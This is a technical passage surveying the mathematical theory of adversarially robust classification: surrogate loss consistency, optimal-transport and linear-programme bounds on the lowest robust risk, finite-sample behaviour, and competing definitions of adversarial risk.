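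Now suppose the scores in the band alternate between $-1/n$ and $1/n$ across 14 stripes of width 0.05, starting with $-1/n$ on the left. As $n$ grows, and the scores outside the band grow with it, the surrogate risk tends to its minimum. But every example that can reach the band can also reach a stripe with the wrong label, so the adversarial risk is 0.7 for every $n$. This is twice the optimum of 0.35 and higher than the risk of giving all inputs the same label.

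The example works because a score near zero is optimal for the surrogate loss where the classes are equally likely, and the adversary can exploit small changes of sign around zero. Frank and Niles-Weed proved in 2023 that this is the only obstacle. A continuous surrogate loss is consistent for adversarial risks exactly when

$$C_\varphi\bigl(\tfrac12\bigr)<\varphi(0).$$

The condition means that a score of zero is not optimal even when the two labels are equally likely. The table gives both sides of the condition for several losses.

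| Loss φ(a) | C_φ(½) | φ(0) | Consistent under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(1 − a, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Exponential, exp(−a) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic, ln(1 + exp(−a)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(1 − a/ρ, 0)) | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(a − 1)) | 0.5 | 0.731 | Yes |

The proof uses the minimax theorem to recover an input-by-input argument. If the surrogate risk of a sequence of scores approaches its minimum, the scores must nearly minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on optimally attacked data. Under the condition above, this keeps the scores away from zero on almost all of the attacked data. An attack that nearly maximises the surrogate loss must then also nearly maximise the number of errors.

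### Convex losses on particular distributions

A loss that is not consistent in general may still be consistent for a given distribution. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows when this happens for data with a density. If $C_\varphi(\frac12)=\varphi(0)$, as for every convex loss, then $\varphi$ is consistent for the distribution exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. "Essentially unique" means that for any two optimal regions $A_1$ and $A_2$ for label 1, every Borel set that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies inside $A_1\cup A_2$ is also optimal.

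The overlapping uniform classes fail this test. The thresholds 0.4 and 1.1 are both optimal, but the striped classifier, which alternates labels between them, is not.

Whether the optimal classifier is unique can depend on the adversary's budget. Suppose the inputs are real numbers and two equally common classes have normal distributions with the same variance and different means. Frank reports that the optimal classifier is essentially unique exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the means. With a larger budget, the adversary can shift the two distributions onto each other, making both labels equally likely at every input. If the means are equal and the variances differ, the optimal classifier is essentially unique at every budget.

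The optimal robust classifier may not be essentially unique even when the Bayes classifier is unique. Frank cites a distribution for which this happens at every positive budget. General conditions for uniqueness remain an open question.

### How fast the errors fall

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed show that the excess adversarial risk of a score is at most its excess surrogate risk, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. This bound can be used to work out how low the surrogate risk must be for the error rate to be acceptable, which consistency alone does not establish.

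They derive this from the minimax theorems, but it also has a direct proof. For any region $A$, the score that equals $\rho$ on $A$ and $-\rho$ elsewhere has a ρ-margin loss equal to its 0–1 loss everywhere, so the lowest surrogate risk is no higher than the lowest adversarial risk. The surrogate loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so the surrogate risk of any score is at least its adversarial risk, and the two minima are therefore equal. Subtracting this common minimum from both risks gives the bound.

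*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) extends linear bounds of this kind to all losses that satisfy the consistency condition above. It also gives linear bounds for other losses, including many convex ones, when the data are not too ambiguous after an optimal attack. For example, without an adversary, if one label has probability at least 0.8 at almost every input, the excess error under the exponential loss is at most five times the excess surrogate risk. The adversarial version requires the stronger condition that the probabilities stay away from ½ on the attacked data. In the example with overlapping classes, each input below 0.5 has only one possible label, but the attack makes the two labels equally likely from 0.4 to 1.1.

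If some classifier has zero adversarial risk, a linear bound holds for any surrogate with $\varphi(0)>0$, and proving it requires no minimax theorem. The surrogate loss is at least $\varphi(0)$ wherever a score has the wrong sign, so the adversarial risk is at most the surrogate risk divided by $\varphi(0)$.

The 2025 paper also proves a distribution-dependent bound for every distribution on which the loss is consistent. For data with a density, this covers convex losses whenever Frank's uniqueness condition holds. Convex losses cannot have a universal bound because they are not consistent for every distribution. It is not known whether any of the paper's bounds are the best possible.

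## What does the distributional form offer, and where does it fail, with finite data?

For a finite sample, the distributional form makes finding the lowest robust risk a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. The computation requires no training, and no classifier can have a lower robust risk on that sample than the value it gives. Difficulties arise in using the sample to learn about the distribution it came from.

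### Making the classes overlap

By the saddle-point theorem, the adversary can move first without changing the lowest risk. Suppose it has moved the classes to $\tilde\mu_1,\dots,\tilde\mu_K$. At each input, the learner then picks the label with the most mass there. The total mass it gets right equals the mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that dominates every moved class, meaning that $\lambda(A)\ge\tilde\mu_i(A)$ for every Borel set $A$ and every class $i$. The learner gets everything else wrong, so the adversary wants $\lambda$ to be as small as possible. Under the 0–∞ cost, the lowest risk is therefore

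$$R^*_\varepsilon=1-\min\bigl\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i,\ W_\infty(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\bigr\}.$$

García Trillos and colleagues introduced this in 2022 as a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a distribution that several given distributions of equal mass can be moved to at the lowest total cost. Here, each class's mass after moving only has to be at most $\lambda$ on every set, so the classes can have different masses. For other transport costs, the problem minimises the sum of $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ and the cost of moving the classes.

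In the earlier example with overlapping uniform classes and a budget of 0.1, the best attack moves class 1 to the interval from 0.1 to 1.1 and class 2 to the interval from 0.4 to 1.4. Each has density ½, so the smallest measure that dominates both has density ½ from 0.1 to 1.4. Its mass is 0.65, so the risk is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, as before.

### Groups of examples that can meet

We can divide $\lambda$ by which classes share each part. If we trace a shared part back to the original data, we find one input from each of the classes involved, all within $\varepsilon$ of a common point. The adversary's problem is therefore to sort the data into such groups.

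This is a multimarginal transport problem, which matches points from several distributions at once instead of two. For every non-empty set $A$ of classes, the unknown is a measure $\pi_A$ on groups $x_A=(x_i)_{i\in A}$ with one input from each class in $A$. The adversary minimises

$$\sum_A\int\bigl(1+c_A(x_A)\bigr)\,d\pi_A(x_A),\qquad c_A(x_A)=\inf_{x'}\sum_{i\in A}c(x_i,x'),$$

while using up exactly the mass of every class. The term $c_A$ is the cost of bringing a group together. Under the 0–∞ cost in Euclidean space, it is zero if the closed balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the inputs share a point, and infinite otherwise.

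A finite sample has finitely many groups. Call a set $G$ of examples mergeable if their labels all differ and their closed balls share a point. A single example always counts. If example $z$ has mass $m_z$ and the adversary puts weight $w_G$ on group $G$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{w\ge0}\ \sum_G w_G\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{G\ni z}w_G=m_z\ \text{ for every example } z.$$

The objective and the constraints are linear in the weights, so this is a linear programme. The lowest risk is one minus its value. With the four examples from the start and a budget of 1, the only mergeable group besides the single examples is the pair at 2 and 3. The adversary puts weight ¼ on this pair and ¼ on each of the examples at 0 and 6. The total is ¾, so the lowest risk is ¼.

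Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) independently derived the same linear programme in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. They describe the data by a conflict hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two examples, and point out that conflicts among three examples affect the optimal risk. Suppose three examples from different classes have mass ⅓ each, and any two can meet. If all three can meet at one point, the adversary puts weight ⅓ on the triple and the risk is ⅔. If only pairs can meet, as with the equilateral triangle in the previous section, the adversary's best option is to put weight ⅙ on each pair, and the risk is ½.

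Knowing which pairs can meet is therefore not enough under the Euclidean distance, unlike under the $\ell^\infty$ distance, which is the largest change in any coordinate. The $\ell^\infty$ balls are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and if every two of a finite number of such boxes overlap, they all share a point.

### Why the value bounds every classifier

Given any weights that satisfy the constraints, the adversary can send each group to a common point. A classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1, so its losses on a group of $k$ examples add up to at least $k-1$. Summing over groups, its risk on the sample is at least $1-\sum_G w_G$. The same attack works against every classifier, including a neural network of any size. The weights need not be optimal, so a solver that stops early still gives a valid lower bound if its weights satisfy the constraints.

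The bound is also the best possible, because every linear programme has a dual problem with the same value. Here the dual is the learner's problem:

$$\max_{g\ge0}\ \sum_z m_z g_z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{z\in G}g_z\le1\ \text{ for every mergeable group } G.$$

The number $g_z$ is the probability that the learner can guarantee for the true label of example $z$. At a point $\tilde x$, the classifier gives label $i$ the largest $g_z$ among the class $i$ examples within $\varepsilon$ of $\tilde x$, or zero if there are none. The adversary can move all the chosen examples to $\tilde x$, so they form a mergeable group and their values add up to at most 1. The learner can give any remaining probability to any label. Wherever the adversary moves $z$, the true label gets a probability of at least $g_z$.

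### Experiments on images

With 100 examples in each of ten classes, there are about $10^{20}$ possible groups of examples with different labels. To reduce this number, García Trillos and colleagues (2024) build groups up one example at a time. A group can be mergeable only if all its subgroups are, so this quickly rules out most candidates when the budget is small. They also limit the size of the groups. A limit of three leaves about 120 million candidates, and a limit of two leaves 451,000.

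Limiting the group size takes options away from the adversary, so the result is still a lower bound. If the limit is $L$, the bound falls by at most

$$\sum_{k>L}\Bigl(\frac kL-1\Bigr)\lambda_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the mass of the part of the optimal $\lambda$ that exactly $k$ classes share. For three examples that can all meet at one point, $\lambda_3=\tfrac13$, so allowing only pairs lowers the bound by at most ⅙. It does fall by exactly that much, from ⅔ to ½.

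García Trillos and colleagues tested this on 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used both Euclidean and $\ell^\infty$ distance, increased the budget step by step, and limited groups to either two or three images. The two limits gave nearly identical bounds as long as the lowest risk was below about 30%.

On a smaller sample of four classes with 50 images each, García Trillos and colleagues could also solve the full problem. In almost all cases, pairs alone gave the exact answer up to a risk of about 30%. Above that, the truncated bounds began to fall below the exact value, especially under the $\ell^\infty$ distance. They consider this range less relevant, because a budget is probably too large to train with if the lowest possible risk is even 20%. They propose using the bounds to choose a budget before running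 adversarial training.

The linear programme's run time depended heavily on the budget, and for larger budgets they stopped it when it exceeded a time limit. They also tried a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds an entropy term to the objective and repeatedly rescales the weights to match the data. For groups of up to three images, its worst-case running time is of order $100^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $100^9$ for the linear programme. It could still be run at budgets where the linear programme was too slow, and its bounds were slightly lower.

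In experiments on three smaller data sets, the number of mergeable groups rose sharply once the budget passed certain thresholds. However, a larger budget does not always lead the adversary to use larger groups. In one example with six points, the best attack at one budget merges three points and leaves the other three alone. At a slightly larger budget, the best attack forms three pairs instead, which raises the risk from ⅓ to ½.

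*Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) avoids listing all the groups by keeping a small collection of them and generating new candidates from it, much as a genetic algorithm does.

A low bound does not mean that a robust network is easy to train, because the optimal classifier can be any Borel function and only has to be robust on the training examples.

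### Cross-entropy and other losses

The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln v$ when the true label gets probability $v$. This is never less than the 0–1 loss $1-v$, so the bounds above also apply to cross-entropy, but they can be far too low. In October 2025 García Trillos and García Trillos showed how to compute the exact minimum. Under the 0–∞ cost, the constraints on the learner stay the same and only the objective changes:

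$$\min_{g\ge0}\ -\sum_z m_z\ln g_z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{z\in G}g_z\le1\ \text{ for every mergeable group } G.$$

This is no longer a linear programme, but it is convex, so every local minimum is global. In the example with four data points, the learner can guarantee the correct label probability 1 at 0 and 6, but its guarantees at 2 and 3 must add up to at most 1. Any split of that 1 is optimal under the 0–1 loss. Under cross-entropy, only an even split is optimal, and it gives a risk of $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$, compared with the bound of 0.25 from the 0–1 loss.

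In the adversary's problem, García Trillos and García Trillos also replace the condition that $\lambda$ dominates every class with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given attack, the best $\lambda$ is the sum of the moved classes. Substituting this $\lambda$ shows that the adversary maximises the conditional entropy of the label given the altered input, which is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing that input.

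They also cover the quadratic loss and a family of losses that lies between the 0–1 loss and cross-entropy:

$$\ell_\alpha(v)=\frac{1-v^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},\qquad 0\le\alpha<1.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the 0–1 loss, and letting $\alpha$ approach 1 gives cross-entropy. The loss increases with $\alpha$, so a bound for one value of $\alpha$ is valid for all larger ones.

Their first test used three classes of 20 random points in the plane. As the budget grew, the lowest risk rose to that of guessing evenly among the three labels, which is ⅔ for the 0–1 loss and $\ln3\approx1.10$ for cross-entropy. The second used 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with groups of at most two or three images. The choice of limit made little difference at small budgets. Under the $\ell^\infty$ distance, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large budgets. García Trillos and García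 Trillos suggest using an intermediate $\alpha$ there, since it still gives a better bound than the 0–1 loss.

At large budgets, the limit on group size also caps the bound. If four equally common classes can all merge and groups can have at most $L$ examples, the learner's best guarantee is $1/L$ on every example. The bounds then level off at the following values.

| Largest group | 0–1 loss | α = 0.75 | Cross-entropy |
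|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 4 (no limit) | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

### A tiny move that halves the optimal risk

So far the sample has been the whole problem. Kim and Kwon study what happens when it stands in for an unknown distribution, and they begin with an example in which the 0–∞ cost behaves badly. It has three classes in the plane, each with mass ⅓ at a single point:

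$$a_1=(0,1),\qquad a_2=(1,0),\qquad a_3=(-1,0).$$

Distance is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates, and the budget is 1. The origin is at distance 1 from all three points, so the adversary can merge all three classes there, which makes the lowest risk ⅔.

If the third point is moved to $(-1-\tfrac1n,\,0)$, it is at distance $2+\tfrac1n$ from both of the others, so the adversary can no longer merge it with either. The adversary can still merge the first two, so the lowest risk is ⅓. As $n$ grows, the data converge to the original three points, but the lowest risk is ⅓ for every $n$ and jumps to ⅔ only in the limit.

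Kim and Kwon note that such jumps go only one way. The lowest risk is upper semicontinuous, so as a sequence of distributions converges, it can end up below the lowest risk of the limiting distribution but not above it.

They also use the example to argue that optimal classifiers need not converge. They claim that every optimal classifier for the original points must give each label probability ⅓ at the origin. This claim is incorrect, since a classifier that gives every input label 1 also has the minimum risk of ⅔. One classifier is optimal for every $n$ and for the limit. It assigns label 1 to the closed ball of radius 1 around $a_1$, label 2 to the rest of the ball around $a_2$, and label 3 everywhere else. The example therefore shows a jump in the risk, but it does not show that optimal classifiers fail to converge.

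### How often the jump occurs

The jump depends on the budget being exactly 1. With a budget of 0.99, no two points can meet, and the lowest risk is 0 before and after the move. With a budget of 1.01, the lowest risk is ⅔ before and after the move once $n$ is at least 50.

This holds more generally. If distributions $\mu^n$ converge to $\mu$, then for any $\delta>0$ and large enough $n$, one can turn $\mu^n$ into $\mu$ by moving all but a fraction $\delta$ of the mass by at most $\delta$, without changing its labels. For $\delta<\varepsilon$, it follows that

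$$R^*_{\varepsilon-\delta}(\mu)-\delta\ \le\ R^*_\varepsilon(\mu^n)\ \le\ R^*_{\varepsilon+\delta}(\mu)+\delta .$$

The lowest risk for $\mu^n$ therefore converges to the lowest risk for $\mu$ unless $R^*_\varepsilon(\mu)$ jumps at this budget. As explained earlier, such jumps can occur at only countably many budgets.

If the inputs are vectors and every class has a density, the lowest risk does not jump as the budget changes. Shrinking the data and the budget by the same factor leaves the lowest risk unchanged. If the factor is close to 1, shrinking the data changes the densities very little, so a slightly smaller budget gives nearly the same risk. In this case, the lowest risk on a random sample converges to the lowest risk on the population at every positive budget.

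Without densities, the lowest risk computed from a random sample can fail to approach the population's lowest risk at an exceptional budget. Suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly along parallel line segments of the same length, directly opposite each other and 2 apart, and the budget is 1. The adversary can merge every example with the one directly across from it, so the population's lowest risk is ½. In a random sample, with probability one, no two examples are directly opposite each other, so the adversary cannot merge any examples from different classes. The linear programme therefore gives a lowest risk of 0 for every sample size.

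### A safe statement from a finite sample

The lowest risk achievable on a random sample is, on average, at most the lowest achievable on the population. Any fixed classifier's sample risk averages to its population risk, but a learner who sees the sample can pick the classifier that does best on it. For someone who wants a lower bound, an error in this direction is less harmful than an overestimate.

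The sample's lowest risk is also stable from one sample to the next. Replacing one of the $n$ examples changes it by at most $1/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about such functions, then gives

$$\Pr\bigl\{R^*_\varepsilon(\mu^n)\ \ge\ R^*_\varepsilon(\mu)+t\bigr\}\ \le\ e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 1,000 random images, one can be 95% confident that the population's lowest risk is no more than 3.9 percentage points below the computed bound. This guarantee needs no smoothness assumption and holds in any dimension, under the 0–∞ cost itself. It gives no upper limit on the population's lowest risk.

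### Classifiers that fit only the sample

A classifier that is optimal for the sample can also do badly on new data. Suppose two classes lie along parallel horizontal lines in the plane, 10 apart, and the adversary's budget is 1. A classifier that is correct within distance 1 of every training example and wrong everywhere else has an adversarial risk of 0 on the sample. But the point 1 unit directly above a new example is more than 1 away from every training example, so the classifier gets it wrong. The adversary can therefore cause an error on every new example, and the population risk is 1 for every sample size.

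This does not depend on an unusual budget, so no useful bound can cover every sample-optimal classifier under the 0–∞ cost without further assumptions about the data. Training with a slightly larger budget $\varepsilon+\delta$ would help. Any new example within $\delta$ of a training example from the same class then gets at least the same guarantee, because its ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies inside the training example's ball of radius $\varepsilon+\delta$.

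### What smoother costs make possible

Kim and Kwon instead replace the 0–∞ cost with a continuous, strictly convex cost that grows faster than distance. Their main example is the earlier penalty $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. Counting the adversary's payment, the probability the learner can guarantee at $x$ is

$$g_i(x)=\inf_{\tilde x}\bigl\{f_i(\tilde x)+c(x,\tilde x)\bigr\}.$$

This guarantee cannot change abruptly. As noted earlier, the adversary never benefits from a move longer than $\varepsilon$. Up to that length, the cost rises by at most $p/\varepsilon$ per unit of distance, so $g_i$ changes no faster than that. A new example close to a training example therefore has nearly the same guarantee, which prevents the failure on the parallel lines.

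The smoother cost also changes the problem. To merge two examples at distance $s$ from each other, the adversary does best to move both to the midpoint, at a total cost of $2(s/2\varepsilon)^p$, and it gains only if this is less than 1. For $p=2$, it will therefore merge only examples less than $1.41\varepsilon$ apart, rather than up to $2\varepsilon$. In the three-point example, the cost of every merger exceeds the gain, so the lowest penalised risk is 0 before and after the move. This removes the jump, but the penalised risk no longer reflects the risk of ⅔ that the closed-ball adversary can cause.

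Strict convexity also limits which distances the theorems cover. Powers of the Euclidean distance satisfy it for $p>1$, but powers of the $\ell^\infty$ distance, common in image experiments, do not. The proof of the generalisation bound below does not use strict convexity, so the bound also covers powers of the $\ell^\infty$ distance.

### Central limit theorems

With such costs, Kim and Kwon prove that the lowest risk on a random sample has an approximately normal distribution when $n$ is large. Let $\mathcal R(\mu)$ be the lowest penalised risk. If the optimal guarantees $g_i$ are unique, then

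$$\sqrt n\,\bigl(\mathcal R(\mu^n)-\mathbb E\,\mathcal R(\mu^n)\bigr)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_i\int g_i^2\,d\mu_i-\Bigl(\sum_i\int g_i\,d\mu_i\Bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the guarantee on a random example. Each guarantee lies between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ is at most ½. With 1,000 examples, the computed risk has a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 percentage points.

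The theorem describes how the sample risk varies around its own average, which may lie below the population's lowest risk. Kim and Kwon remove this bias in a second theorem by blurring both the sample and the population with random noise. The difference between the two blurred risks, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, then converges to a normal distribution with mean zero as $n$ grows. However, this result is centred on the blurred population's risk, which can differ from the original population's.

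When the guarantees are not unique, the lowest risk on a sample may not be asymptotically normal. Suppose two equally common classes sit at the same point. The guarantees can then be any two numbers that add up to 1. The lowest risk on a sample is the share of the rarer class, which is never above ½. Its distance below ½, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converges to half the absolute value of a standard normal variable.

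Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, provided the optimal attack leaves part of at least one class unmerged. Their proof shows that the two-class problem is an optimal partial transport problem, in which one chooses how much mass to match as well as how to match it. For three or more classes, they prove that the optimal attack is unique when the classes have densities, but the central limit theorems still have to assume that the guarantees are unique.

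### Sample size and dimension

The generalisation bound concerns a classifier $f^n$ that is optimal for the sample. Its excess penalised risk on the population is at most

$$2\max(2,L_c)\,W_1(\mu,\mu^n),$$

where $L_c$ is the greatest rate at which the guarantees can change. Here the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$ allows changes of label, at a cost of 1. For the cost $(d/\varepsilon)^p$, one can take $L_c=p/\varepsilon$. The bound therefore gets steadily worse as $p$ grows and the cost approaches the 0–∞ cost.

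If the data have a finite third moment, known results on how fast the empirical distribution converges to the true one give the following rates for the average excess risk.

| Dimension of the inputs | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\ln(1+n)}$ | slightly more than 4 times as much |
| $d\ge3$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | $2^d$ times as much |

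An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the bound would take $2^{784}$ times as much data. For data with bounded support, Kim and Kwon also give a rate of $n^{-1/k}$ for any $k$ greater than both 2 and a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension. If the images lay on a ten-dimensional surface, halving the bound would take a little over a thousand times as much data. These are upper bounds for a learner who can choose any Borel classifier. Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and losses other than the 0–1 loss to future work.

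### Measurability when rebuilding the classifier

For a finite sample, the classifier built from the guarantees is always Borel, because it takes finitely many values on sets formed from finitely many closed balls. For a general distribution under the 0–∞ cost, the classifier may not be Borel, so García Trillos and García Trillos assume that it is in their theorem for general losses.

This affects only exact optimality. They also show that continuous, bounded solutions of the learner's dual problem come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. If closed balls are compact, each of these solutions yields a Borel classifier, so the formula always provides nearly optimal Borel classifiers. An exact solution may be discontinuous, but in that case the limiting argument in the previous section provides an optimal Borel classifier for the 0–1 loss.

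## Which works catalogue the adversarial models, and do they agree?

Pydi and Jog named the data-perturbing and distribution-perturbing adversaries in 2019, but Staib and Jegelka had already published a result connecting the two in 2017, and Tu and co-authors had published another version. Pydi and Jog point out that both versions assume a measurable map that sends every input to an exact worst point, and such a map doesn't always exist.

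### The two catalogues by Pydi and Jog

The 2019 paper compares the two adversaries for any finite number of labels, but most of its other results are narrower. Its formula for the lowest risk applies to two equally common classes and classifiers whose region for one label is closed. Pydi and Jog work out optimal classifiers for some normal, uniform and triangular distributions on the real line, and compute the lowest possible risk on four image data sets. For losses other than the 0–1 loss, they give only upper and lower bounds, under convexity and smoothness assumptions.

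Pydi and Jog include an example to show that a limit on the average move can make the adversary strictly stronger. One class is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the other sits at 0, and the budget is ¾. The average distance between the classes is ½, so a $W_1$ adversary can merge them and force a risk of ½. Pydi and Jog put the lowest risk under data perturbation at ⅜. This is wrong, because a data-perturbing adversary with that budget can also force a risk of ½ by moving every example to the point ½. The example works with a budget of ⅜. The data-perturbing adversary can then merge the examples at 0 only with inputs up to ¾, so the lowest risk is ⅜, while the $W_1$ adversary can still force ½.

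*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) is the widest of the catalogues. In it, Pydi and Jog define the risk through closed balls, closed expansions, maps, kernels and the ∞-Wasserstein distance, and give conditions under which these definitions agree for a given classifier. One part covers two classes, the 0–1 loss and arbitrary decision regions, while another allows any finite number of labels and general losses. The results on the lowest risk, minimax theorems and optimal classifiers cover only two classes. The tables of equivalences have no entry for the open-ball risk.

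### Three models for many classes

García Trillos and colleagues filled both gaps in 2023. They compare the open-ball, closed-ball and distributional models for any finite number of classes, and their distributional model allows many transport costs besides the 0–∞ cost. But they consider only the 0–1 loss and leave out maps, kernels and closed expansions. They also assume that bounded sets have compact closure, which *The Many Faces* does not require.

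They say the earlier literature, including *The Many Faces*, relates the closed-ball and distributional models only for two classes. This is fair for results about optimal classifiers but not for results about the risk of a given classifier, because Pydi and Jog's theorem for general losses already covered any finite number of labels.

The table lists the models by paper. It includes Peng and Yang's 2025 paper on regression, which the next part describes. The last column gives the conditions under which the risk is defined when the classifier and the loss are Borel.

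| Model | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst point in a closed ball | mentioned, then replaced | $R_{\oplus\varepsilon}$ | $\overline R_\varepsilon$ | $L_{OA}$ | completed measures |
| Worst point in an open ball | – | – | $R^o_\varepsilon$ | – | none |
| Closed expansion | – | $R_\varepsilon$ | – | – | none |
| Measurable maps | mentioned | $R_{F_\varepsilon}$ | – | – | none |
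| Markov kernels | $R_\varepsilon$ | $R_{K_\varepsilon}$ | – | – | none |
| New distribution within $W_\infty$ distance ε | $\hat R^\infty_\varepsilon$ | $R_{\Gamma_\varepsilon}$ | 0–∞ cost | – | none |
| New distribution, other limit or cost | $\hat R^p_\varepsilon$ | – | general cost $c$ | – | a Borel cost |
| New input distribution, labels drawn afresh | – | – | – | $L_{DA}$ | label probabilities wherever inputs can go |
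| Worst point, response unseen | – | – | – | $R_{A,q}$ | completed measures and a Borel set of permitted moves |

The 2019 and 2022 papers define $R_\varepsilon$ differently. In the 2019 paper, it is the risk under a kernel adversary, which equals the closed-ball risk. In the 2022 paper, it is the risk under the closed expansion, which can be higher.

### Sorting adversaries by what they see

Peng and Yang study regression, where the learner predicts a number, and they sort adversaries by what they know. An output-aware adversary sees the input and the response before moving the input, as the data-perturbing adversary does. A second kind of adversary changes the distribution of the inputs. Peng and Yang's own adversary, who doesn't see the response, lies between these. It knows the true regression function $f$, which gives the average response at each input. If $A(X)$ is the set of points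 to which it may move $X$, its squared-error risk for an estimate $\hat f$ is

$$\mathbb E\sup_{x'\in A(X)}\bigl(\hat f(x')-f(X)\bigr)^2 .$$

They show that this risk is close to the objective of TRADES, the training method that balances ordinary error against sensitivity. With squared error and equal weights, let $T$ be the TRADES objective minus the variance of the noise. If the adversary may also leave the input unchanged, the risk is between $T/5$ and $2T$, so an estimator brings the risk to zero exactly when it brings $T$ to zero.

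The distributional model in Peng and Yang's catalogue treats labels differently from the earlier models. In the models of Pydi and Jog and of García Trillos and colleagues, an example keeps its label when its input moves. In Peng and Yang's model, the adversary changes only the distribution of inputs, and a new label is then drawn at the new input.

This undermines Peng and Yang's claim that, for a suitable set of distributions, the distributional loss is always at least as large as the output-aware loss. They cite Pydi and Jog, among others, but in Pydi and Jog's theorem each label stays fixed, and the claim fails when responses are drawn afresh. Suppose there is no noise and the learner has found $f$ exactly. An output-aware adversary can still cause errors by moving inputs to places where $f$ has a different value. A distributional adversary cannot, because the new response matches the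 prediction wherever the input is moved.

### Errors judged by a different label

The same question about labels divides the literature on classification. Suppose every input $x$ has a true label $c(x)$, and the adversary moves $x$ to $x'$, where the classifier gives the label $h(x')$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions by what they compare with $h(x')$:

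- The corrupted-instance risk counts an error if $h(x')\ne c(x)$. This is the usual risk, as in the closed-ball model.
- The error-region risk counts an error if $h(x')\ne c(x')$, so the classifier must be wrong about the moved input itself.
- The prediction-change risk counts an error if $h(x')\ne h(x)$, whatever the true labels are.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the usual risk "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball".

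The earlier example with four data points shows how much the choice matters. The points at 0 and 2 have label 1, those at 3 and 6 have label 2, and the budget is 1. Suppose the true label changes at 2.5.

| Classifier | Usual risk | Error-region risk | Prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 2.5 (the true labels) | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Threshold at 3.5 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Label 1 everywhere | ½ | ¾ | 0 |

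A different classifier is best under each definition. With the threshold at 3.5, for instance, the adversary cannot move the example at 2 as far as 3.5, so the example is safe under the usual risk. But the adversary can move it to 2.8, where the true label is 2 and the classifier still gives label 1, so it counts as an error under the error-region risk.

The usual risk and the error-region risk agree if the true label never changes within the adversary's reach. With a budget of 0.4, both are 0 for the threshold at 2.5, ¼ for the threshold at 3.5, and ½ for the constant classifier. The prediction-change risk agrees with them if the classifier is also right on all clean examples. With the same budget, it is 0 rather than ¼ for the threshold at 3.5, because the classifier mislabels the clean example at 3 and no allowed perturbation changes that prediction. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody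 (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider image classification a natural setting in which all three definitions coincide.

The usual risk and the error-region risk can differ by the maximum amount when small changes alter the true label. Gourdeau and colleagues consider strings of bits whose label depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the true label. If the adversary can flip one bit, the true labelling therefore has a usual risk of 1 and an error-region risk of 0.

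### The error-region risk is not always lower

The error-region risk is the more lenient definition in these examples, but it can also be the stricter one. Suppose the true label of a random string is 1 only if 15 particular bits are all ones, while the classifier requires those 15 and another 85 to be ones. Almost every string has true label 0, and the classifier also outputs 0. To make the classifier output 1, the adversary must change every zero among the 100 bits to a one, which takes about 50 changes on average. To make the classifier wrong about the altered string, the adversary only has to do this for the 15 bits that determine the true label, which takes 7 or 8 changes on average. The true label is then 1, but the classifier still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues find that a standard learning algorithm often produces rules that, like this one, require too many bits, so they look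 more robust under the usual risk than under the error-region risk.

They also show that a low error rate is enough for an attack. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of random strings of 10,000 bits, an adversary who may change about 117 bits can raise its error-region risk to 50%. Mahloujifar and colleagues extend this kind of result to other spaces in which most points are close to any set that has at least half the probability.

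### The error-region risk in distributional form

The measurability problem remains. The error-region risk is the probability of the set where $h$ and $c$ disagree, thickened by $\varepsilon$. This thickened set may not be Borel even if $h$ and $c$ are Borel measurable, and the same repairs apply.

The identity between the pointwise and distributional risks applies too. If $\rho$ is the distribution of inputs and $\bar\rho$ its completion, then for Borel $h$ and $c$,

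$$\sup_{W_\infty(\rho,\nu)\le\varepsilon}\nu\{h\ne c\}=\bar\rho\bigl(\{h\ne c\}^{\oplus\varepsilon}\bigr).$$

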